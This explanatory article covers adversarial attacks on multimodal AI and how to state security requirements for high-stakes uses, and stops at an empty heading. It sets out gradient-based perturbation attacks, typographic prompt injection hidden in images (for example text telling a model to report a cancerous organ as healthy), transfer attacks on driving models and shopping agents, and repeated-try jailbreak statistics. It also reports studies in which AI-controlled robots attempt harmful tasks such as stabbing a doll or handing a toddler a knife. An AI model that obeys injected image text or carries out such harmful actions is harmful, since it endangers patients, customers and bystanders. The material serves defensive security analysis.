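# Security requirements for high-stakes multimodal AI and the problem of adaptive attackers

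## Multimodal models and adversarial inputs

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, sound or video as well as text. Companies use these models in tools that read scanned documents, answer questions about photographs and operate software from pictures of the screen. Like other neural networks, multimodal models can fail when someone deliberately alters an input, often with a change too small for a person to notice. Ordinary use rarely exposes this weakness, which researchers have known about in deep image classifiers since 2013. It matters most where somebody stands to gain from a wrong answer. That person won't stick to the inputs a tester tried, and may study the system's defences and design an attack around them. A security requirement therefore has to describe the attacker as well as the test, and both depend on how an image gets into a language model.

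### From pixels to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a dog on a lawn and asks what animal it shows. The computer stores the photo as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue. A language model can't use these numbers directly. It works on tokens (words or pieces of words), and it first turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. So the photo has to be converted into embeddings too.

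Most current models do this with a vision encoder and a projection. The vision encoder is a neural network that its developers have usually trained beforehand on a great many images. It cuts the photo into small squares, called patches, and computes a list of numbers for each patch that captures what is there. The projection, usually a much smaller network, converts those lists into the language model's embedding format. The language model then takes in the converted patches together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole chain as one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

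$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer; E is the encoder, P the projection and f the language model. The semicolon denotes joining the image's embeddings to the question's, after which the language model processes image patches exactly as it processes words. The three components differ greatly in size. In the system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), the projection has 50 million and the language model has 743 billion.

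Real systems differ in the details. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL model family (Qwen, 2025), the projection merges each 2×2 block of encoder outputs into a single visual token, and extra connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Most models in Google's Gemma 4 family use patches of 16 by 16 pixels and cap each image at a limit between 70 and 1,120 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

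The system that Lee and colleagues studied mostly recognizes an object, such as a dog, before its language model starts. A simple linear test on the projection's output could already separate object from background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers together added at most 0.03. This is only one system, but the result suggests that an attacker who can change the encoder's output can largely change the picture that the language model works from.

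Some multimodal models no longer use a vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model sends patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. It is the only model without a vision encoder among the 18 downloadable models compared in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026). In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) argue that such models learn to encode images internally anyway. In Gemma's case, the internal representation of an image hardly depends on the accompanying text for the first 12 of 48 layers. Removing the encoder shouldn't remove the vulnerability, since an attacker can still make small changes to the pixel values.

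### The attacker's problem

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, meant to make the model fail in a way the attacker wants. This intent distinguishes it from glare, blur or the effects of a cheap camera. Accidental damage often has little effect on a model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues found no clear overall loss of accuracy when they added moderate noise to the images in a set of exam-style questions, or moderately changed the images' brightness and saturation. Severe noise lowered their model's accuracy by 21 points.

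Changes chosen by an attacker can do far more damage. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, a much-studied open model that pairs a language model with the popular vision encoder CLIP. They asked it to caption photographs and scored the captions by their similarity to human-written ones. The score fell from 121 to about 6, although the attack changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the drops aren't directly comparable, but this one is much larger. The attack had already distorted the image features at the projection's output, where those of an attacked image had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 to those of the clean original (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction).

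To state the attacker's problem exactly, one needs the model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For a correct answer y made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, it is

$$L(x, q, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q)$$

In words: take the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer, given the image, the question and the tokens before it, and add up the negative logarithms. Training pushes this number down by adjusting the model. The attacker leaves the model alone, adjusts the image, and pushes the number up:

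$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\ q,\ y)$$

The perturbation δ holds one number for every colour value in the image, so x + δ is the altered image. The condition under "max" limits the attacker. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest shift in any single colour value, up or down, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest shift the test allows. Strength can also be measured in other ways, such as by the overall size of the change across the image, but the largest shift is the common choice for pictures.

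Papers usually write the budget as a fraction, say ε = 8/255, because the software rescales colour values from 0–255 to 0–1. Each value may then move by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A pixel with red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 200 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128 in red, 56 to 72 in green and 192 to 208 in blue. Few people would spot the difference. But the limit applies to each value separately, and all of them may move at once. The version of CLIP in LLaVA takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which makes 338,688 colour values. With 17 permitted settings for nearly every value, the number of permitted images has more than 400,000 digits. An image picked at random would most likely do nothing, so the attacker has to search for one that works.

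The perturbation budget of 8/255 is a convention. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) already used it for small colour photos, while *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2023), an early test of multimodal models, deliberately used smaller budgets of 1/255 or 4/255.

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct y with a chosen text and minimises the loss, which makes the model likely to produce exactly that text. This is usually harder to achieve but more useful to the attacker. Someone who doctors a scanned invoice, for example, wants the system to read a particular sum, and gibberish would only draw attention. Malik and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 25 photographs with three chosen captions each,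 searching for up to 10,000 steps. LLaVA with its ordinary encoder produced the attacker's caption nearly every time, at both 4/255 and 8/255.

The output an attacker chooses need not describe the image. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used altered images to make models that normally gave harmless replies produce abusive language. Some attackers don't specify the exact wording of the output. A survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, gives this case its own formula, in which the attacker maximises the probability that the output contains some kind of forbidden content.

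An attacker can also put an instruction into an image as readable text and rely on the model to obey it, which requires no optimisation. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) calls this typographic prompt injection. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested it with a picture of a tiger containing a line of text that told the model to say hello instead of describing the image, or to act as if the animal were a cat. Every model could read the text, but only the larger ones, including GPT-4o, followed the instruction correctly. Vulnerability therefore increased with the ability to follow instructions. The attack worked even though the vision encoder processed the image correctly, whereas an adversarial perturbation works by making the encoder's output wrong.

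The pixel budget is also a poor measure of such text, because black letters on a white sign change colour values by the maximum amount. The text can also be placed in the physical world. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which text still misled models after researchers had printed it and photographed the printout. A model that resists pixel changes of up to 8/255 may therefore still be misled by a sticker. The two methods can overlap, since an attacker can draw letters faint enough to fit within a pixel budget, but testing a model against one method doesn't show that it resists the other.

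### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can check all the permitted images, so testers search. Their standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues established as the reference attack. It relies on the gradient, which states for every colour value how the loss would change if that value rose slightly. PGD starts at or near the original image, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

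$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, q, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, and Π pulls the result back into the allowed range. (The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself.) Computing the gradient requires full access to the weights of the model or a similar one.

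A model's measured robustness depends on how hard the tester searches, even when the budget is fixed. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photos to resist attack, then attacked it with a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Any error that PGD finds is real, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is robust. Mądry and colleagues did have some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case, because searches from 100,000 random points around each of several images reached nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points could exist. Later testers have used stronger attacks. Malik and colleagues lowered LLaVA's caption score to about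 6 with 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a variant that sets its own step size. When they attacked the surviving images again with more precise arithmetic and several reference captions, the score fell below 2, still at 8/255.

### Why images are easier to search than text

PGD suits images because colour values vary almost continuously. An image file stores whole numbers, but the 256 levels lie close together and the network computes with fractions, so an attacker can nearly always try a slightly redder pixel. Text is harder to attack this way because no word lies halfway between "dog" and "cat", and the attacker has to swap whole words. The gradient may point in a promising direction among the embeddings where no word exists.

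In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two of the best text attacks of the time, giving each up to 30 tokens to make a model produce toxic output. With the attacker's tokens placed after the question, the better attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model with some. To check whether the low figure reflected robustness, the researchers ran the attacks on cases where brute force had already found a working input. The attacks still missed it, which showed that they were too weak to separate a robust model from a fragile one. The researchers guessed that better text attacks would come.

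Attacks on text get around the discreteness of words in several ways. Some replace tokens one position at a time and keep the changes that help, while others evolve candidate texts over successive generations. *GhostPrompt* (2026) replaces the discrete choice of a word with an adjustable probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, which can be optimised with gradients. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranks words by their influence and substitutes at most one per text. Text is therefore also vulnerable, although it takes more work to search than images do, and readers can see a changed word but may not notice a colour shift of 8.

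Converting images into discrete tokens may not give them the same protection as text, because an attacker can still alter the pixels, which are continuous. Some models do convert an image into tokens from a fixed list, much like words. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked the components that do this conversion and found that small pixel changes could alter the resulting tokens and impair classification, image search and captioning.

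### Sound and video

A sound recording is also a row of numbers. The encoder-free Gemma 4 model takes in 16,000 of them per second, in 40-millisecond chunks. A perturbation changes these numbers slightly, as it would change pixels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an attack on speech recognition that produces a recording very similar to an existing one, but which the system transcribes as any text the attacker chooses. Video is a sequence of images, and the attacker can alter all the frames or only a few. In their general formulation of the problem, Jain and colleagues give each type of input its own perturbation and budget, because a limit of eight colour steps has no equivalent in a waveform. Of the 65 studies whose experiments they tabulate, 58 involve images or video, only 9 involve audio, and 4 deal with video specifically, so the published figures on attacks against multimodal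 models mostly concern still images.

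## What makes a deployment high-stakes

Misreading a photograph does little harm in an app that captions holiday pictures. In a hospital or a car the same mistake can injure someone, and it becomes a security problem once somebody wants it to happen. A deployment is high-stakes and security-critical if it meets four conditions:

1. Its failure causes serious harm, such as an injury or a large financial loss.
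2. Someone gains from causing the failure. The gain is often money, but revenge or publicity can be enough.
3. That person can influence what the model sees, for instance by supplying a file, altering an object in front of the camera or tampering with the video feed.
4. The output takes effect before anyone checks it.

A deployment is high-stakes only if all four conditions hold. An app that names the paintings in a museum does no serious harm when it errs, even if someone fools it on purpose. A model that tracks storms in satellite images could do great harm by missing one, but few people would gain from that and fewer still could alter the images. A bank whose clerks compare every scanned cheque with the model's reading can catch errors, as long as the clerks look carefully. The conditions describe a use, so the same model can be high-stakes in one company but not in another. They also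 differ from the legal category of high-risk systems, which legislators define mainly by area of use.

### Accidents and attacks

A system is safety-critical if its accidental failures can do serious harm, and security-critical if someone may choose to make it fail. Many systems, such as robots, are both. Dirt lands on a lens by chance, but an attacker looks for the place where interference will do the most damage, and can reuse an input that works. Suppose a model misreads one image in a million. If images arrive by chance, an operator who handles a thousand a day will wait almost three years for an error, on average. An attacker who has found one of the misread images can cause an error every day, so worst-case risk must be calculated separately.

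The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) records an accident in which a humanoid robot made violent, uncontrolled movements during testing and endangered workers. The record attributes the accident to badly tuned balance software and mentions no attacker. AI models that control robots from camera images can also fail without being attacked. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models by giving them control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations. One of the models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, although the models nearly always behaved well when the same situations were presented as written hypotheticals. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figure does not estimate how often a household robot would do this.

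The Russian news report *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes RoboSpoof, a laboratory experiment in which Robocurve, a company that builds tests for AI-controlled robots, compared accidental and deliberate interference with a robot's cameras. Five leading models took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras. They received five tasks that they should have refused, such as stabbing an object that was in fact a baby doll, or pouring someone a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. In 300 trials the cameras worked normally, and the models attempted the harmful task 81 times (27%). In another 300 the researchers blurred every frame, as a dirty lens might, and the models attempted it 263 times (88%). In the last 300 the researchers edited the frames to make the scene look harmless, so that the doll appeared as an apple and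 the bleach bottle carried the label of an ordinary drink, and the models attempted the task 291 times (97%). The bottles were empty and the electrical socket was dead. A separate AI model judged whether each run counted as an attempt, so the percentages measure decisions to act rather than how often someone would get hurt.

Blur looks almost as dangerous as an attack in these totals, but the gap was large for one of the five models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon attempted the task in 45% of trials with blurred pictures and 85% with faked ones, while the other four attempted it in 97% to 100% of trials with blur alone. An operator who tested Gemini only with blurred cameras would have found about half the failure rate that an attacker controlling the video could cause.

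The 97% result from the faked frames mostly shows how much harm control of the camera feed makes possible, whichever model is in charge, since a person who saw an apple on the screen would also cut it. The blur result reflects worse on the models, because they carried on when they could not identify what was in front of the arm.

Someone who can give a robot orders may not need to tamper with its cameras to cause harm. In RoboHarm, an earlier Robocurve test on real arms, three models received five hazardous instructions 20 times each, with the cameras untouched. They explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 22 of the 300 trials (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97 of its 100 trials (Downing, 2026, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*) and completed it in 60. Anthropic's Claude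 Fable 5.1 refused all 20 times to stab a doll but made no safety refusals on the other four tasks. Both models also took part in RoboSpoof, where the attempt rate with clear pictures was far lower. This suggests that attempt rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks and their wording, and RoboHarm used only one wording for each instruction.

### Looking for a motive

Motive is the hardest of the four conditions to judge. For example, a model that looks for tumours in scans at an ordinary hospital appears to be only safety-critical, because nobody seems to want a stranger's cancer missed.

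*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists cybercriminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and political actors engaged in cyber warfare as possible attackers. A blackmailer could make money by threatening to corrupt a whole hospital's readings, whoever the patients are. Other people may want a particular result, which could be a false alarm as well as a missed illness. A patient might want a scan to show an illness that an insurer will pay for, or to hide one from an employer. A company testing a cancer drug would prefer its patients' tumours to look smaller.

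The study was a simulation, not an attack on a working hospital system. The researchers used images from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly suspicious cancers, three patients for each of six kinds of image, including CT scans, ultrasounds and photographs of skin. They asked four models from 2024 to describe the images, with and without an added instruction to report the organ as healthy. They put the instruction in the text of the request, in the image itself or in an image sent just before it. In some versions, they made the lettering in the image faint or tiny so that a person would be unlikely to notice it.

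Adding the instruction raised the rate of missed cancers from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Faint or tiny lettering worked about as well as large, clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint lettering was much less effective on the two Claude models. All four models are now old, and the figures can't be applied to current ones.

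Even without an attacker, a hospital would have had good reason to reject these models, since even the best of them missed about one obvious cancer in six. The finding more likely to hold for later models is that the attack requires no knowledge of the model's weights, only a chance to change a file on its way to the model. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive images from outside practices, sometimes on unprotected discs. A malicious browser extension could also alter what a doctor sends to the company that runs the model.

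A workable test of whether the hospital's tumour reader is security-critical is to take each possible wrong output and ask what kind of person would benefit from it and how that person could reach the input. Being able to imagine a saboteur is not enough, because that is true of every system. If the hospital controls every file from the scanner to the screen, and no payment or legal decision depends on the reading, it may be reasonable to treat the reader as safety-critical only. That judgement can become wrong without any change to the model. For example, once an insurer begins to settle claims automatically from the model's output, people have a new motive to manipulate it. Where a single failure could kill many people, it is safer to assume a motive without identifying a particular attacker, because blackmailers and hostile states will have one.

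### Access to what the model sees

Outdoors, anyone can put things in front of a camera. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a black-and-white striped pattern that can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports that written words in the surroundings can take over a camera-guided machine's decisions without any hacking of its software. Both are research findings rather than reports of crimes.

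Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, studied an attacker who doesn't know the driving model's weights or design and can't send it trial questions, since a stranger can't query somebody else's car. They therefore used a transfer attack, computing the altered images on other models, mainly CLIP, and hoping that these would also mislead the model in the car. The alterations pushed the image towards a false but coherent account of the traffic and reversed how safe the scene appeared.

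The attack was tested first on models answering questions about traffic scenes, and then in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where it digitally altered the camera images by up to a tenth of the colour range. The simulator scores a drive by how much of the route the car completes, with deductions for offences such as running a red light. The attack lowered the average score from 49.3 to 40.0, a drop of 19%, compared with an average drop of about 7% for ten other attacks. In one attacked run, the car left a straight road and drove into a fence. A real attacker would need access to the car's camera or software to make digital changes like these.

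A laboratory test with printed patches came closer to what a passer-by could do. The researchers stuck the patches on a model stop sign and an obstacle vehicle, then sent two small robot cars around a track they had built. They set no perturbation budget in this test, so there was no limit on how conspicuous the patches could be. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs collision-free without the patches and 2 of 18 with them.

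That is a large drop, but it is weak evidence about cars on public roads. The robot cars failed more than a quarter of their runs with nobody interfering, and they relied on a research model and a second language model that turned its commands into wheel speeds. Wang and colleagues also compared the patched objects only with bare ones, so an arbitrary sticker of the same size might have caused some of the failures by covering part of the stop sign. The test does show that printed paper can be enough to influence such a system, so an operator can't rule out attackers just because the car's software is well protected.

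### Acting before anyone checks

A shopping agent browses a web shop and buys things for its user. Of the cases here, it gives an attacker the clearest motive and the easiest access, because sellers gain from every sale and routinely upload product pictures. If the agent pays without asking the user, a mistaken purchase goes through immediately.

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) tested two such agents in a staged shop with no real customers or payments. Each agent received an order such as "buy a sweater", looked at screenshots of the shop and chose where to click. One agent ran on a version of LLaVA and the other on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. Both models have about 7 billion parameters. The attacker could alter the picture of one product by up to 16 of 255 steps per colour value, and wanted the agent to buy that product instead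 of the right one. Each figure below comes from 630 trials.

| Product picture | Correct purchases, LLaVA | Correct purchases, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Altered by PGD without a random start | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| Altered by PGD | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| Altered by an attack computed on CLIP | 33.1% | 84.5% |

The paper gives attack success rates of 53% to 67% against LLaVA and 7% to 16% against Qwen2.5-VL. These rates count every trial without a correct purchase, so they include mistakes the agents also made without an attack. Subtracting those mistakes leaves an effect of 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen2.5-VL.

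The most successful attack used four versions of CLIP and did not use the weights of the complete agents. Lacking those weights mattered less for LLaVA, because one of the four was the 336-pixel version that LLaVA uses as its vision encoder. This overlap may explain part of the gap between the two agents. Paredes La Torre suspects that differences in architecture explain the gap, and warns against extending the result to other models or to real shops, where page content changes and customers have to log in.

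Buying the wrong sweater isn't serious harm, and a customer can usually return it. This deployment becomes high-stakes only if the goods are valuable or the purchases are numerous, so an operator can't judge the risk by the harm from one mistake. If agents as robust as Qwen2.5-VL made 10,000 purchases a day from pages with a doctored picture, the strongest of the three attacks would add about 1,400 wrong purchases daily.

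Asking the customer to confirm each purchase would remove much of the danger, since a small perturbation that misleads the agent leaves the picture looking the same to a person. But confirmation only helps if the reviewer looks at something the attacker hasn't corrupted. A customer who sees only the words "sweater, confirm?" can't tell which product the agent chose. Similarly, a doctor has to look at the scan as well as the model's report that an organ looks healthy. In RoboSpoof, a supervisor watching the faked video would also have seen an apple, and would have needed a separate camera or a view of the table to detect the attack.

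The reviewer also needs time and the power to stop the action. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts double-check highly critical decisions, but they also describe healthcare workers as stressed and overworked. A doctor with a few seconds for each scan may approve whatever the model wrote. The fourth condition then still holds, even though the hospital's procedures include a human check.

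### The record of real attacks

The experiments with hospital images, cars, shops and robot arms all took place in simulations or laboratories, and the robot accident the OECD recorded had no known attacker. A sceptic could reasonably object that few real cases have come to light, and that criminals would be using these attacks if they were as practical as researchers suggest. On this view, operators should spend their money on the failures they already see.

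A lack of known cases is still some evidence that attacks are rare. Criminals tend to choose the easiest method that works, and stealing a password or bribing an employee may be easier than searching for pixel changes that fool a model. If operators investigated their failures carefully for years and found no attacks, that would be good evidence that few people were currently attacking those systems, and a fair reason to put other work first, especially where losses are small and reversible.

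How much it proves depends on how well anyone looks. Suppose that a fraction p of inputs are attacks, and that investigators recognise each attack with probability d. The chance that they find none among n inputs is

$$(1 - pd)^n$$

This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/(nd). Suppose a shop reviews 10,000 purchases and finds no attacks, and its reviewers would recognise one attack in ten. The shop can then say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the purchases, or about 30, were attacks.

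There are reasons to expect d to be low. A perturbation of a few colour steps is hard to see, and many operators won't keep the exact image their model received. Ordinary errors can also hide attacks. The LLaVA shopping agent failed in 9.8% of trials without any attack. If one purchase in a hundred involved the strongest attack, the overall failure rate would rise only to about 10.4%, and a manager tracking it would probably not notice. Operators are likely to record a successful attack as a malfunction if it looks like one. Companies that discover an attack may prefer not to disclose it.

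Past frequency is also a poor guide to the future when someone causes the harm deliberately. Accident rates usually change slowly unless the system or its surroundings change, but attacks can go from none to many as soon as someone finds a profitable method and others copy it. Deploying more systems that act on images without a human check would also give attackers more targets worth the effort. An empty record therefore reflects what attackers have done so far and is very weak evidence of whether the system would withstand an attack. The operator of a shopping agent with a good returns policy can wait for the first confirmed attack and learn from it, but the operator of a car or a robot that works near people can't, because that attack may kill someone.

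## Average-case safety scores and worst-case security

An operator who can't wait for a first attack has to estimate the risk from tests. Most published safety results for language models are averages that measure how often a model behaved well on a fixed list of inputs. A model can score almost perfectly on the list and still fail whenever an attacker wants it to, because the attacker can use inputs that aren't on it.

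### Two definitions of risk

Average-case risk is the loss to expect on an input drawn at random from some fixed distribution D, such as the photographs that customers normally send:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)\sim D}\big[L(x,q,y)\big]$$

As before, x is the image, q is the question, y is the correct answer, and 𝔼 is the average over D. L can be the loss that an attacker tries to raise, or it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the second case, the risk is a failure rate, and the average-case score is 1 minus the risk.

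To get the worst-case risk, let an attacker alter each image before the model sees it:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\ q,\ y)\Big]$$

Worst-case risk can never be lower than average-case risk, since the attacker can always leave an image unchanged, but it can be much higher. For example, PGD more than quadrupled the error rate of a classifier for small photos that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack.

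The formula still averages over the original images. This suits an attacker who has to work with whatever the camera sees, such as a particular road junction. But someone doctoring an insurance claim may have fifty photographs of the damaged car and needs only one that works. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the quantity above adversarial risk and reserve the term worst-case risk for an attacker who can pick any input that could occur. They use adversarial risk as a stand-in because nobody can search every possible input, whereas a tester can at least run PGD around a known image and already knows the right answer for it.

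Average-case risk is also easier to measure than worst-case risk. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of an average. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen images, its estimated failure rate is 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. Worst-case risk can't be estimated this way, and an attack such as PGD gives only a lower bound on it because the attack may miss failures. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between that bound and the true risk the model's obscurity to that attack. The problem is common, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attackers who optimised against a deployed defence have repeatedly broken defences that had held against a fixed set of attacks.

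### What safety benchmarks compute

A typical safety benchmark for language models is a list of a few hundred harmful requests, such as one for help with a phishing website. The tester sends each request to the model, and a judge, often another language model, marks the reply as harmful or not. The result is a refusal rate or an attack success rate. Some benchmarks wrap the requests in known jailbreaks, wordings that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. Others include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch models that refuse too much.

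These are static tests, the most common kind in the field. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 tested only for known kinds of risk with triggers chosen beforehand. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks already understood. In 166 of the 210, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, and just 36 distinguished minor harms from severe ones.

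Static tests are good at showing whether a model refuses plainly worded dangerous requests and whether an update has made it worse at this. They can also show that a model has become so cautious that it turns away harmless users. But they provide little evidence about how a model handles wordings that aren't in the test. Maloyan (2026) states in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that an attack success rate is a sound estimate of a model's vulnerability only with respect to the fixed family of attacks in the test. Reporting static results separately from results against newly generated attacks is therefore sensible, as *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) does with 11 static tests and three attack methods that generate new prompts.

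A refusal rate doesn't measure even the average probability of harm, because benchmarks don't contain requests in the proportions in which people make them. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful or toxic content. Such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of a large collection of real conversations. The products are about 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 15,000, a sixfold difference that the refusal rates alone don't show. This correction makes sense only for ordinary users. An attacker who wants hate speech may ask for nothing else, so the relevant rate is the 4.9% of requests that the model failed to refuse, before the attacker has tried any rewording.

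Judges make mistakes too. If α is the true chance that an attack succeeds, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the measured success rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. In their example, two systems that attackers beat exactly half the time come out at 60% and 46%, although the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. The distortion is far worse for rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, and the judge catches 90% of real failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the truth, unless someone checks the flagged replies by hand.

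### From one attempt to thousands

A model that fails on 1 input in 10,000 has an average-case score of 99.99%, and a benchmark of 500 inputs has a 95% chance of finding no failure. An attacker who drew inputs at random from the same distribution would need 10,000 tries on average to find one, and an attacker with access to the model's gradients or a good guess would usually need far fewer. The attacker can then reuse the failing input and share it with others.

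Most language models choose their words partly at random, so an input may fail only some of the time. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 693 tries and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. Attackers can automate 5,000 requests, so even a failure rate this low gives little protection if they can retry freely.

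However, real tries are not independent, mainly because some requests are much easier to get through than others, so the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose one request in a hundred works 10% of the time and the other 99 never work. The average is again 0.1% per try, but after 5,000 tries at each request the attacker has succeeded with only 1% of them, instead of the 99.3% given by the formula. This helps a defender if the attacker needs one particular request. But an attacker who can use any of the hundred has about a 90% chance of succeeding by trying each one 22 times.

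An experiment in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) shows the size of the error. On a sample of 100 harmful requests, a static test broke an undefended model on 33 and a defended one on 11. If those had been the odds for every try, ten independent tries would have broken the models on about 98 and 69 requests. An attacker who had ten tries but never saw the replies succeeded on 70 and 41. The static test therefore underestimated the danger by more than half, while the calculation that assumed independent tries overestimated it. Letting the attacker read the replies raised the numbers only to 72 and 48, so most of the increase here came from repeated tries.

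Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar increase without any attack method. They took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, in which Llama 2 7B, an old open model, gave harmful answers to 31% on the first try. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt, with more randomness, and for 83% of the prompts at least one answer was judged harmful. The two figures come from different judges, and some of the prompts were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). Still, anyone comparing attack success rates needs to know how many tries each attack was allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 answers per request to choose from, while another scored 31% with only one.

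Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a spread of success chances, one for each request, described by a Beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β). For large N, the share of requests that an attacker breaks within N tries is then approximately

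$$1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where C depends on α and β. This α describes the spread and has nothing to do with the true success rate in the judge formula. In one of their simulated settings, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average try succeeds 9% of the time. A single shared p of 9% would imply that 50 tries break 99% of requests. With the spread, 50 tries break about 66% and 1,000 tries about 89%. The hard requests hold out for a long time, but more of them keep falling.

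In tests on real models, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. The attack with the higher success rate on the first try also isn't always the more dangerous one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered the prompt's text started with a lower success rate than a more sophisticated attack, but had a higher one by 15 tries.

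Dependence can also have the opposite effect. An attacker who reads each refusal may write a better prompt next time, which raises p. But the operator may notice hundreds of suspicious requests and close the account, ending the attempts. A benchmark that sends each prompt once measures neither the attacker's learning nor the operator's response.

### Fixed templates and adaptive search

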